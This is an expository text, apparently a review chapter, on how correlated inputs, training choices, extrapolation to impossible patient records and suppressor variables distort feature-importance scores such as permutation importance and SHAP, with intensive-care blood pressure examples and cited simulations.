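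Many training procedures also add a penalty for large weights. Ridge regression adds $\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ to the squared error. For the same total weight, this penalty is smallest when the weights are equal. For example, $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, while $2^2 + 0^2 = 4$. Ridge therefore makes the weights more equal, even when they should differ. Suppose $Y = 2X_1 + \varepsilon$, so that $X_2$ has no effect of its own. With $\lambda = 0.1$, ridge gives weights of 1.28 and 0.62. The permutation scores are 3.6 and 0.8, while the true weights would give 8 and 0.

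The lasso adds $\lambda(|w_1| + |w_2|)$ instead, which is the same for weights of 1 and 1 as for 2 and 0, so it doesn't even out the weights. In the two-input example it reduces both weights by the same amount, and the smaller one reaches zero first. Which of two near-duplicates keeps a nonzero weight can therefore depend on which patients were in the sample. With exact copies, the error and the penalty are the same however the weight is split between them, so the split depends on details of the software.

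In a random forest, each split in a tree can use only a random subset of the features. If two of five features are available at each split, $X_2$ is available without $X_1$ three times in ten, so the trees make some splits on the near-copy that they would otherwise have made on the original. The forest averages over its trees, which spreads the credit across both inputs. If every split could use any feature, the trees would split on the slightly better input more often.

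Training a neural network adjusts random initial weights step by step. A linear model trained the same way shows why the starting weights matter. In the example, gradient descent corrects errors in the sum of the weights 39 times faster than errors in their difference, because the sum has a far larger effect on the predictions. Suppose the weights start at 0.8 and −0.8, and each step moves them by 0.1 times the gradient of half the squared error. After 50 steps, the sum is almost exactly right, but 78% of the initial difference remains, so the weights are 1.62 and 0.38 and the permutation scores are 5.2 and 0.3. Starting from −0.8 and 0.8 instead swaps the two inputs' weights and scores.

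Deep networks can also reach the same accuracy in different ways. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports an experiment with 100 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds. The models had to identify which of two people a pronoun referred to, and their accuracy ranged only from 0.960 to 0.965. Their tendency to link occupations with gender varied far more. Its correlation with the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and the tendency was almost unrelated to accuracy. The inputs were sentences and the experiment did not compute removal scores, but it shows that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ in which correlated cues they use.

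Accuracy on intensive-care data can be just as insensitive to the seed. *ICare-DT* (2026), a paper on forecasting the course of intensive-care patients, reports results for five seeds of the network that encodes each patient's record. For predicting low blood pressure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) ranged from 0.8166 to 0.8179. The AUC is the probability that a patient who develops low blood pressure receives a higher predicted risk than one who does not. A developer could not choose among five such models on accuracy, and would notice any differences in their importance scores only by computing the scores for all five.

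The average score over seeds describes the training procedure but may not describe any of the models. If half of the networks have weights of 2 and 0 on the two inputs and the other half have 0 and 2, the average permutation score is 3.9 for each input, although every network ignores one of them. Reporting the spread alongside the average is more informative.

### Noise features that outrank real ones

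When some pairs of inputs are more strongly correlated than others, inputs with no effect of their own can even score highest. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) trained random forests on 1,000 cases with five inputs and averaged the importance scores over 1,000 runs. The outcome was again $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise with a variance of 1, and the other three inputs had no effect on it. When the inputs were independent, or when every pair had a correlation of 0.8, $X_1$ and $X_2$ scored highest. When the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ was 0.5 and all other pairs stayed at 0.8, the three inputs with no effect outranked both.

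The reversal occurs because $X_1$ has a covariance of $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ with the outcome, while each noise input has a covariance of $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$. A tree choosing a single input for its next split therefore tends to prefer a noise input. If every correlation is 0.8, the covariances are 1.8 for the real inputs and 1.6 for the noise inputs, so the tree tends to prefer a real input. The correlations among the three blood pressures are similarly uneven, because mean pressure correlates more strongly with the other two than they do with each other.

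The scores in this example are impurity importance, which adds up how much each feature's splits reduce the squared error during training. This score is not removal-based, so the simulation does not show how permutation importance or LOCO would rank the five inputs. But if the forest's trees split mainly on noise inputs, its predictions depend on those inputs, and shuffling them, as permutation importance does, will change the predictions.

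Together, the three noise inputs linearly explain 2.95 of the 3 units of variance in $X_1 + X_2$. A linear model that used only them would have an extra squared error of 0.05, and its permutation scores would be about 0.76 for each noise input and zero for both real ones. With a model that had learned the true relation, LOCO would rank the inputs correctly, but it would give each real input a score of only 0.04 and each noise input zero.

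Fröhlich and colleagues propose to correct the training instead of the score. In their method, local sample weighting, the algorithm reweights the training cases each time a tree considers feature $p$ for a split:

$$w^p(x) = \frac{P(x_p)}{P(x_p \mid x_{-p})}$$

In the reweighted data, the feature is independent of all the others. A patient whose systolic pressure is unusual given the other readings receives a large weight, because such patients show what systolic pressure does on its own. When correlation is strong, these patients are rare and can dominate the calculation. The analyst therefore sets a minimum for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, but this leaves some correlation in place. In the main comparison of forests, the minimum was 25% of the cases.

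That comparison used 250 simulated datasets per setting and a score from 0 to 1 for how well the importance ranking separated real inputs from noise. In one setting with 100 inputs and 5,000 cases, the outcome was $X_1 + X_2$ and a noise input correlated at 0.8 with both. The ordinary forest scored 0.417, the value for a ranking that puts the noise input first and the two real inputs next. Reweighting raised the score to 0.656. When inputs had only three possible values, reweighting raised the score from 0.417 to 0.999 with 5,000 cases but did not raise it with 500. Both forests separated the inputs almost perfectly when there was only one real input or when the real inputs belonged to different correlated groups.

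With continuous inputs, the two forests explained almost the same share of variance in new data, 0.885 and 0.888. The shares differed clearly only on data with independent inputs, at 0.445 and 0.668. Accuracy on ordinary test data would therefore not have shown which forest's ranking to trust. Reweighting also has a limit in intensive care. If a formula links the three blood pressures exactly, no patient has an unusual systolic pressure given the other two, so there are no patients to give more weight to.

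### Rank agreement with and without correlation

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino described a simulation in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff. They used two artificial datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, one with independent features and one with correlated features. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, and applied four explanation methods to each, including SHAP and permutation importance. They then compared the resulting feature rankings with the ranking of the true weights, and repeated the exercise 500 times.

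The rank correlation for the top ten features was close to 1 for every method when features were independent. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and the rank correlation was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three features with the largest true weights dropped out of the top ten.

Cickovic and Serafino stress that the correlations were mild, with a median absolute value of about 0.20. However, some pairs were more strongly correlated, and these may have caused much of the damage, since the simulation did not test weak and strong correlations separately. The comparison also assumes that the only correct ranking is the one given by the true weights. As the two-input derivation showed, a linear model that has learned the true weights keeps the same permutation scores at any correlation. A drop in the accuracy of permutation rankings therefore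 points mainly to models that learned different weights or, in the case of trees, a different kind of function. For SHAP with conditional replacement, a ranking that differs from the weights would not be an error, because the method measures something other than the weights.

### Inputs that help by cancelling noise

The noise inputs in the forest example predicted the outcome because they correlated with real ones. A suppressor variable, by contrast, carries no information about the outcome on its own but improves predictions by removing noise from another input. For example, a blood pressure sensor may sit above or below the level of the patient's heart, and a sensor 10 cm too low adds about 7 mmHg to the reading. The sensor's height doesn't affect the patient's survival, but a model that receives the height as an input can correct the reading.

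Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from a minimal version of this situation. The outcome $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

where $\eta$ is noise. With weights of 1 and −1, the model computes $x_1 - x_2 = z$ and makes no errors. If the noise has a variance of 1, shuffling $x_2$ raises the squared error by 2 and shuffling $x_1$ raises it by 4. The suppressor thus gets half the score of the only informative input. LOCO with linear models gives 0.5 and 1, because without $x_2$ the model can no longer remove the noise.

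Wilming and colleagues calculate the scores for a more general version in which the noise in the two inputs is only partly correlated. Permutation importance, setting the weight to zero, and SHAP with either marginal or conditional replacement all give the suppressor a nonzero score. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input. A few methods give the suppressor a score of zero, such as plotting the average prediction against each input separately.

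Whether a nonzero score is a mistake depends on what importance means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome. Under this rule, a doctor would not be misled into concluding that sensor height is a risk factor. But Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, point out that an optimal model must use suppressors, so a hospital that dropped the sensor height column would get worse predictions.

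*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppression in causal terms. Sensor height and true pressure are unrelated across all patients, but both affect the reading. Among patients with the same reading, a lower sensor therefore implies a lower true pressure. The removal score reflects this relation, which exists only once the reading is known. A high-scoring input that has no association with the outcome on its own is a likely suppressor, although an input that matters only through an interaction, like each of the two coins, would look the same.

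### Evidence from clinical models

The most extensive test of random initialisation on clinical time series concerns attention weights, which some networks compute to decide how much each part of a patient's record contributes to the prediction. Researchers often read these weights as importance scores. In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained 1,000 randomly initialised variants of an attention-based LSTM, a network that processes a record step by step. The tasks were to predict mortality and to classify patients by severity. For the same patient, the attention weights differed significantly between variants and were not consistently concentrated on the same variables at the same times.

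Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is unreliable for explaining clinical decisions. This result does not apply directly to removal-based scores, because two networks can have different attention weights yet respond the same way when an input is removed. The variation by itself also does not show that correlation is the cause. Still, an analyst who trains one network and reports one attribution cannot tell how much of it depends on the seed. Repeating the experiment with permutation or masking scores would show whether those scores vary as much.

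The type of model also affects the scores. In *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*, Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2022) trained four models on the eICU database, which covers more than 200,000 intensive-care stays in the United States in 2014 and 2015. All four used the same inputs, mainly the most abnormal value of each vital sign and laboratory test in the first 24 hours.

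| Model | AUC | Effect of a high temperature on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.871 | lowers it |
| Adaptive boosting, a series of small trees | 0.863 | lowers it |
| Logistic regression | 0.855 | lowers it |
| Naive Bayes | 0.816 | raises it |

Mostly the same features were important across the models. Age and the level of consciousness, for example, were important in all four. But the effects of individual values differed between models. One patient's temperature of 40.6 °C was the second-strongest factor in favour of survival in the random forest and the logistic regression, but the strongest factor in favour of death in naive Bayes. Another patient's low white blood cell count favoured survival in the logistic regression and death in adaptive boosting. The confidence intervals for those two models' AUCs overlapped.

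Correlation is only one possible reason why the models disagree. A logistic regression can only make risk rise or fall steadily with temperature, so it cannot treat both fever and hypothermia as dangerous. Naive Bayes assumes that the inputs are independent among patients with the same outcome, so it gives two near-duplicates full credit each instead of dividing it between them. This might help explain why it alone ranked blood carbon dioxide pressure highly, since that input overlaps with other blood-gas values. Stenwig and colleagues also calculated SHAP values differently for different models. They leave the causes of the disagreements to future work.

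### Why another hospital may get different scores

If the split depends on correlations in the training data, it also depends on how a hospital takes its measurements. The following argument is an inference from the formulas, not a finding from a study comparing hospitals.

Suppose that risk depends only on the blood pressure from an arterial line, $X_1$, and that $X_2$ is the pressure from an arm cuff. Hospital A records both every hour, so their correlation is 0.95. Hospital B uses the cuff twice a day and carries the last value forward, which lowers the correlation to 0.5. Both hospitals train the ridge model from the earlier example, with $Y = 2X_1 + \varepsilon$ and $\lambda = 0.1$.

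| | Weights | Permutation of $X_1$ | Permutation of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1.28 and 0.62 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Hospital B | 1.77 and 0.10 | 6.9 | 0.02 |

The cuff pressure seems to matter at hospital A but not at hospital B, even though blood pressure relates to risk in the same way at both. Real hospitals would also differ in their patients, treatments and equipment, which could make the difference in apparent importance larger or smaller.

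Measurement habits can also create correlations with the outcome. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes kidney-injury records in which the usual timing of creatinine tests produces a spurious link between the time of day and the diagnosis. A model trained on such records might rely on the time of day, but there would be no reason to expect the same effect at a hospital with a different laboratory schedule.

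*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, notes that models with similar validation accuracy can differ substantially on data from a different distribution. In the blood pressure example, hospital A's model has an extra squared error of 0.05 at hospital A and 0.45 at hospital B, where the cuff reading is often out of date. The model's permutation scores also change, from 3.6 and 0.8 to 4.3 and 0.4, without retraining.

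## Removal that creates impossible patients

Many removal scores depend on a model's predictions for patients who could not exist, and models that predict equally well for real patients can disagree about these impossible ones. For example, a patient might have a blood pressure of 120/70 mmHg and a mean pressure of about 87. To score systolic pressure, permutation importance replaces the 120 with another patient's value, perhaps 60 from someone in shock. The altered record now has a systolic pressure of 60, which is below both its diastolic pressure of 70 and its mean of 87. No patient can have these values, because systolic pressure is the highest point of each pressure wave, diastolic pressure is the lowest, and the mean lies between them.

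*Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) mentions the same contradiction, as well as patients whose minimum oxygen saturation is above their average. The MIMIC-IV table has a minimum, maximum and mean for each of 122 features, so removal could create that kind of contradiction in any of them.

Checking for a systolic pressure below the diastolic would catch few of the altered records. Suppose the two pressures are normally distributed, with means of 120 and 70 mmHg and standard deviations of 20 and 12. After shuffling, systolic pressure is below diastolic in only about 1.6% of records. But in about 75% of records, the recorded mean pressure is more than 3 mmHg away from the value the formula gives for the systolic and diastolic pressures.

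Training adjusts a model only to reduce its errors on real records. For inputs unlike any of those records, the output depends on the type of model and the details of training, and nothing in the data makes it correct. Statisticians call prediction for such inputs extrapolation.

### Two models that agree on every real case

Suppose that $X_2$ always equals $X_1$, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the outcome is $Y = X_1$. Compare two models:

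$$f_A = X_1, \qquad f_B = X_1 + 5(X_1 - X_2)^2$$

The bracketed term is zero in every real case, so both models predict perfectly and would score the same on any test set from the same population.

Shuffling $X_2$ does nothing to $f_A$, which ignores it. In $f_B$, the shuffled value $X'_2$ no longer matches $X_1$, and the error is $5D^2$, where $D = X_1 - X'_2$. As the difference of two independent values, $D$ is normal with a variance of 2. For a normal variable with mean zero, the average fourth power is three times the squared variance, here $3 \times 2^2 = 12$. The squared error therefore rises by

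$$\mathbb{E}\big[(5D^2)^2\big] = 25\,\mathbb{E}[D^4] = 25 \times 12 = 300$$

A model that predicted 0 for everyone would have a squared error of only 1. LOCO scores both inputs zero whichever model the analyst starts from, as it does for any exact copies.

The score of 300 accurately describes $f_B$. If a software fault corrupted $X_2$, the predictions would go badly wrong, and a hospital might want to know that. But the score does not show how $X_2$ relates to the outcome or how $f_B$ makes its predictions for real patients.

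When the correlation is high but imperfect, real cases limit the extra term somewhat. The term then adds $300(1-r)^2$ to the squared error on real data, while the error after shuffling $X_2$ stays at 300.

| Correlation $r$ | Squared error of $f_B$ on real cases | After shuffling $X_2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 300 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 300 | 400 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 300 | 10,000 |

Training would quickly eliminate the term at a correlation of 0.5. At 0.99, the term adds error equal to 3% of the outcome's variance, and a model trained on a small or noisy sample could easily keep a similar term.

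A developer can also exploit this gap. Mase and colleagues cite work by Slack and others on an algorithm that treats real people unfairly but appears fair under SHAP, because SHAP also evaluates it on artificial combinations of inputs, where it behaves differently.

### Simulations with forests and neural networks

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, tested how ordinary models behave when shuffling breaks a correlation. They generated 2,000 cases with ten features and the outcome

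$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4 + X_5 + 0X_6 + 0.5X_7 + 0.8X_8 + 1.2X_9 + 1.5X_{10} + \varepsilon$$

Each feature was uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The features were independent except for $X_1$ and $X_2$, whose correlation parameter was 0 or 0.9. Hooker and colleagues trained a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units, ranked the features by permutation importance, and averaged the ranks over 50 simulations.

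With independent features, all three models ranked the features by their weights. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear model kept this order. The forest and the network ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above the equally weighted $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, and often above $X_9$, which has a larger weight. Hooker and colleagues report ranks, not the sizes of the scores. On their scale, where 10 is the most important rank, the five equally weighted features should average 6. Moving above the other three gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ an average of 7.5, and moving above $X_9$ as well gives 8.5.

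A second experiment lowered the weights of $X_1$ and $X_2$ to 0.8, which corresponds to a rank of 4, and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. More data removed the overrating when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong, where the average rank never fell below 5.

A smaller simulation shows why forests make this error. Only $X_1$ affected the outcome, and $X_2$ was correlated with it at 0.9. Within the range of the real cases, the forest's predictions followed $X_1$. Where one feature was high and the other low, the predictions depended on both features. Each tree's splits sort the training cases into groups called leaves, and the tree predicts the average outcome in a leaf. If a leaf covers a region with no training cases, that average comes from cases where both features are high or both are low.

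For the patient with a systolic pressure of 60 and a mean of 87, trees that split on systolic pressure use the outcomes of patients in shock, while trees that split on mean pressure use those of stable patients. The forest averages the two, so shuffling systolic pressure changes the prediction even if only mean pressure affects the outcome.

Extrapolation only partly explains why two features with equal weights both rise in the ranking. Hooker and colleagues add that a correlated pair carries a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on it more often. Unrealistic combinations and the choice of splits may therefore both contribute to the forest's ranking in Altmann's simulation.

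Neural networks fail in a different way. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on data of this kind and found that the networks' predictions differed much more away from the real cases. Shuffling a feature creates cases in those regions, so arbitrary fluctuations in the predictions look like importance.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats the ten-feature simulation and reports the scores themselves. A model with the true weights gives $X_1$ a permutation score of 0.167, twice the variance of a uniform feature, at any correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest's score rose above this value, but the scores of the linear model and the network stayed close to it. The network's squared error was about 0.01, the same as the noise variance, so it had learned the sum almost exactly. It apparently continued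 the sum into the empty regions, which suggests that correlation alone does not make a network extrapolate badly.

Borgonovo and colleagues take the score under conditional replacement, 0.033, as the correct value at 0.9. By that standard, even the linear model's score for $X_1$ is five times as high as it should be. The gap comes from the replacement rule, not extrapolation, because the linear model is right everywhere.

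Borgonovo and colleagues' analysis of Boston house prices shows how large the errors can become. A linear regression that included products of feature pairs explained 92% of the variance in test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised its squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices was 84. When they restricted the shuffled values to plausible ones, the error rose by 0.72. Some of the difference between the two increases reflects redundancy, but unrestricted shuffling also produced a long tail of extreme predictions.

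SHAP had the same problem. For one house worth $8,800, it attributed $448,000 to the property tax rate, and the calculation included a predicted price of about minus $1 million. A random forest on the same data was much less affected because its predictions are averages of real prices and cannot leave the observed range, whereas products of features have no such limit.

### Proposed alternatives

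Hooker and colleagues advise against shuffling a feature and using the original model to measure its importance. They suggest drawing the replacement from the feature's conditional distribution, retraining after dropping or shuffling the feature, or combining conditional replacement with retraining, which they consider closest to a gold standard. All of these lowered the ranks of $X_1$ and $X_2$ at a correlation of 0.9, but each requires at least one more model. Mase and colleagues avoid artificial records by averaging predictions over real cases that resemble the one in question, a form of conditional replacement.

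Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object that these remedies underrate features that are redundant but influential, and they consider this underrating as harmful as extrapolation. Their score keeps the inputs close to the data by changing a feature in small steps around real cases and adding up the resulting changes in the prediction. In the example above, the slope of $f_B$ with respect to $X_2$ is $-10(X_1 - X_2)$, which is zero in every real case. A score built from such slopes gives $X_2$ no importance in either model. In a linear model, the score depends on a feature's weight and variance but not on its correlations.

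In Zhu and Apley's own comparisons, the rankings agreed with permutation importance when the model extrapolated reliably and were closer to the true ranking than permutation importance when it did not. Borgonovo and colleagues built two different scores from local effects and found that the results depended on the step size.

### The TRIP test

Retraining for every feature is expensive, so an analyst may first want to check whether extrapolation affects the permutation scores at all. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test for random forests that measures how far a shuffled case lies from the training cases that determine its prediction. For a case $x$ and a forest of $t$ trees, this distance is

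$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{x_\ell \in \mathcal{L}_i(x)} d(x, x_\ell)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} |\mathcal{L}_i(x)|}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i(x)$ is the set of training cases that share a leaf with $x$ in tree $i$, and $d$ is the straight-line distance. Suppose two features are nearly always equal. A real case at (1, 1) shares its leaves with close neighbours. Shuffling the second feature might move it to (1, −1.5), where the leaves contain cases near (1, 1) or near (−1.5, −1.5), each about 2.5 away.

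Some distance remains even after shuffling an independent feature, so the test needs a benchmark. Foote and Krizanc add a feature of random numbers, which is independent of everything else. For each real feature, the null hypothesis is that shuffling it produces the same average distance as shuffling the random one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Add the random feature and train the forest.
2. Shuffle the feature of interest and record the distance for each case, then do the same for the random feature.
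3. Subtract the second distance from the first in each case, and average the differences.
4. Swap the two distances at random within each case and recompute the average, many times over.
5. Take as the p-value the share of recomputed averages that are more extreme than the original.

A low p-value is evidence of extrapolation. The test assumes that the two distances are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Foote and Krizanc say that this clearly holds, but equal averages don't guarantee it, because the differences must also be symmetric around zero. The distances also depend on the features' units, so the features need comparable scales.

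The simulations used 500 cases and eight features with equal weights. When two features had a correlation of 0.75, their p-values were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the independent features had median p-values well above 0.5. The test also flagged two features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are dependent but uncorrelated. In a block of three features with correlations of 0.25, the middle half of the p-values ran from roughly 0.3 to 0.75, and shuffling inflated the scores very little.

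Foote and Krizanc judged TRIP by whether it flagged features whose permutation scores far exceeded their scores under conditional replacement. Such a gap does not prove that extrapolation caused an error, because it also appears in a linear model with the true weights. TRIP detects that shuffled cases are far from the data, but it cannot show whether the forest's predictions for those cases are wrong.

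The test also becomes unreliable when there are many features, because distances between cases become similar whichever feature the analyst shuffles. In simulations with 50 to 150 cases, p-values for dependent features rose as the number of features grew from 10 to 250, and adding cases helped only slightly. In an intensive-care table with 409 columns, a high p-value would therefore be weak evidence that a feature is independent of the others.

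Foote and Krizanc suggest compressing the features into a few components before computing permutation scores, with each component a weighted sum of some of the original features. They reduced 630 genes from a prostate cancer dataset to seven components, three of which still showed signs of extrapolation. Each score then describes a component instead of a gene.

### Masking with a constant

Replacing a value with a constant can produce equally impossible records. If the analyst sets $X_2$ to its mean of 0, $f_B$ becomes $X_1 + 5X_1^2$, and its squared error rises by $25 \times 3 = 75$. The error of $f_A$ still does not change.

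A systolic pressure of 0 mmHg is impossible in a patient whose mean arterial pressure is 87. But many models receive rescaled inputs in which zero represents the average. If the average systolic pressure is 120 mmHg, masking it changes nothing for a patient at 120/70, so its importance score is zero even if the model relies on it heavily. For a patient in shock with a pressure of 70/40 and a mean arterial pressure of 50, masking raises the systolic pressure to 120. The diastolic and mean pressures still indicate shock, but the formula for mean arterial pressure now gives 67 instead of the recorded 50.

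The model processes the constant as a measurement, here a healthy one. In a linear model with weight $w$, masking a value $x$ with a constant $c$ changes the prediction by $w(x - c)$. The score thus measures the effect of departing from normal, which may be what a doctor wants to know when an alarm goes off. It does not measure the effect of leaving the value unknown. A normal lactate result may be good evidence that a patient will survive, but masking it with a normal value assigns it no importance.

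A constant can also coincide with a sign of disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, describe pressure recordings of the gullet where low values mean that normal muscle contractions are absent. They study integrated gradients, a method that tracks how the output changes as the inputs move from a reference to their actual values. An all-zero reference matches the recording where contractions are missing, so those places receive little or no importance.

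Geiger and colleagues argue that a reference should be medically plausible, close to the patient's own recording and free of signs of the disease. They used generative models to produce such references for three medical imaging datasets, and the resulting attributions were more accurate than those based on zeros, blurring or random noise. But even a perfect reference of this kind shows how the patient differs from a healthy version of the same person, not what the model loses without a measurement.

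For MIMIC records, Yeo and colleagues tested replacing values with the training median but preferred the patient's own value of the same variable at the nearest time, which they considered more realistic. That value is usually more realistic, but a systolic pressure from an hour before the onset of shock would still be inconsistent with the current mean pressure.

### When the problem is mild

Extrapolation does little harm in an additive model, which adds up a separate function of each input:

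$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

An additive model applies a separate function to each feature and sums the results, so shuffling gives each function only values that occurred in training. A systolic pressure of 60 is rare but real, and the model evaluates it separately from a mean arterial pressure of 87, even though no patient could have both at once. Logistic regression without interaction terms is additive on the log-odds scale. Masking with the average is usually safe for these models too, but masking with zero may not be if zero lies outside the observed range.

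Additivity does not prevent distorted scores if training has not determined the separate functions. When $X_2$ always equals $X_1$, the additive model $X_1 + 12(X_1 - X_2)$ also predicts perfectly for every real case, but shuffling $X_2$ raises its squared error by $2 \times 12^2 = 288$. In practice, a penalty on large weights would rule out this model.

Weak dependence also limits the damage, because real cases then cover most of the combinations that shuffling creates. Both Hooker and colleagues' second experiment and the block with correlations of 0.25 in the TRIP simulations support this. But an analyst also has to consider dependence among three or more features. Changing only one of the three blood pressures breaks the formula that links them, even if no pair is very strongly correlated.

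The effect of impossible records on an importance score also depends on how error is measured. A mortality model predicts a probability between 0 and 1, so shuffling cannot raise its squared error by more than 1. Logarithmic loss, which many such models minimise in training, has no upper limit. If an impossible record leads the model to predict a 0.1% risk for a patient who died, the loss for that case is 6.9, about ten times the loss from a prediction of 50%.

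## Drawing the missing value from its conditional distribution

Conditional replacement draws the substitute value from similar patients, which avoids impossible records such as a systolic pressure of 60 mmHg with a mean pressure of 87. However, nobody knows the true conditional distribution, so the analyst has to estimate it, and errors in the estimate change the score. Conditional replacement also changes what the score measures, as the credit given to body mass index in the mortality model showed.

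### Shuffling within groups of similar patients

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the aim with a hospital example. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher mortality, but this association disappears among patients who were equally ill beforehand. Once a model includes severity of illness, the complication rate adds little or nothing to its predictions. Ordinary permutation importance may still give the complication rate a high score, because shuffling it also breaks its link with severity.

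In statistical terms, ordinary shuffling tests whether a feature is independent of both the outcome and the other features. A high score can therefore result from either kind of dependence. Strobl and colleagues want to test only whether the feature $X_j$ is independent of the outcome $Y$ once the other features $Z$ are known:

$$H_0: \; X_j \perp Y \mid Z$$

Their method for random forests has four steps:

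1. Choose the features to condition on, for example those whose correlation with $X_j$ is at least 0.2.
2. In each tree, collect all the values at which the tree splits these features, and divide the patients into groups at those values.
3. Shuffle $X_j$ within each group, using only patients that the tree did not see in training.
4. Measure how much the tree's accuracy falls, and average over all trees.

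Strobl and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 12 features. The first four had pairwise correlations of 0.9 and weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were independent and had weights of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the last four had no effect. Ordinary permutation importance gave the correlated features scores that were much too high. With conditional permutation, the correlated features with a weight of 5 scored about the same as the independent ones with a weight of −5. The correlated features with weights of 2 and 0 still scored too high, but by much less.

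Strobl and colleagues count the near-equal scores as a success because they match the weights, but exact conditional replacement would not produce them. The other features predict all but 13% of the variance of each correlated feature. In a model with the true weights, the exact scores would therefore be about 6.6 for a correlated feature with a weight of 5 and 50 for an independent one. A forest is not the true model, but the mismatch with the reported scores suggests that the groups were too coarse to hold the correlated features fixed.

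The two-input model $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$ shows the effect of coarse groups. When the analyst shuffles $X_1$ within groups of patients with similar $X_2$, the squared error rises by $2(1 - R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variance of $X_1$ that lies between groups. At a correlation of 0.95, equal-sized groups give these scores:

| Groups | $R^2$ | Score of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shuffling) | 0 | 2 |
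| 2 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Exact conditional replacement | 0.90 | 0.195 |

Groups can also be too small. Splitting 20 features once each produces about a million groups, so most patients would be alone in theirs. Shuffling would leave their values unchanged, so the score would be close to zero however important the feature was. Strobl and colleagues argue that conditioning too strictly does no harm in theory, and that the limited depth of each tree keeps the number of groups manageable in practice. Debeer and Strobl (2020), however, warn in *Conditional permutation importance revisited* that conditioning on every other feature would limit the effect of shuffling.

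Debeer and Strobl also found problems with how the original software chose the features to condition on. By default, it included any feature with a p-value below 0.8 in an association test, so about four in five unrelated features would pass by chance. The test could also miss curved relations between continuous features, and larger samples led to the inclusion of features with only trivial correlations. The scores varied more than necessary from one simulated dataset to the next.

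Debeer and Strobl's new version chooses which features to condition on separately in each tree, using a test that also detects curved relations, and lowers the default cut-off to 0.05. They treat the cut-off as a way to adjust what the score measures. With no features included, the score is ordinary permutation importance, and including more moves it towards a feature's unique contribution. Two studies that both report conditional permutation importance may therefore have measured somewhat different things.

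### Conditional Shapley values in a linear model

Shapley values require the expected prediction for every set of known inputs, not only for the set that lacks one of them. Consider the model $f = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, where the inputs are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$. If only $x_1$ is known, the best guess for $x_2$ is $rx_1$, and the reverse holds if only $x_2$ is known. The expected predictions are

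$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(1) = (b_1 + r b_2)x_1, \quad v(2) = (b_2 + r b_1)x_2, \quad v(1,2) = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$$

Averaging over the two orders of entry gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(1) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(1,2) - v(2)\big] = b_1x_1 + \frac{r}{2}\,(b_2x_1 - b_1x_2)$$

The first term, $b_1x_1$, is the Shapley value under marginal replacement. The second term transfers credit between the inputs, so it appears with the opposite sign in $\phi_2$, and the total does not change.

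If the model ignores $x_2$, then $b_2 = 0$ and

$$\phi_1 = b_1x_1 - \frac{r}{2}\,b_1x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{r}{2}\,b_1x_2$$

Marginal replacement gives the unused input $x_2$ an importance of zero, but conditional replacement gives it credit because $x_2$ helps predict the model's output when $x_1$ is unknown.

Suppose a risk score equals minus the standardized pressure from an arterial line, and the patient's record also contains a cuff pressure that the score does not use. The two pressures have a correlation of 0.95. A patient two standard deviations below average on both has a risk score of 2. Conditional replacement assigns 1.05 of this score to the arterial pressure and 0.95 to the cuff pressure. If the cuff pressure were only 1.5 standard deviations below average, the score would still be 2, but the shares would be 1.29 and 0.71.

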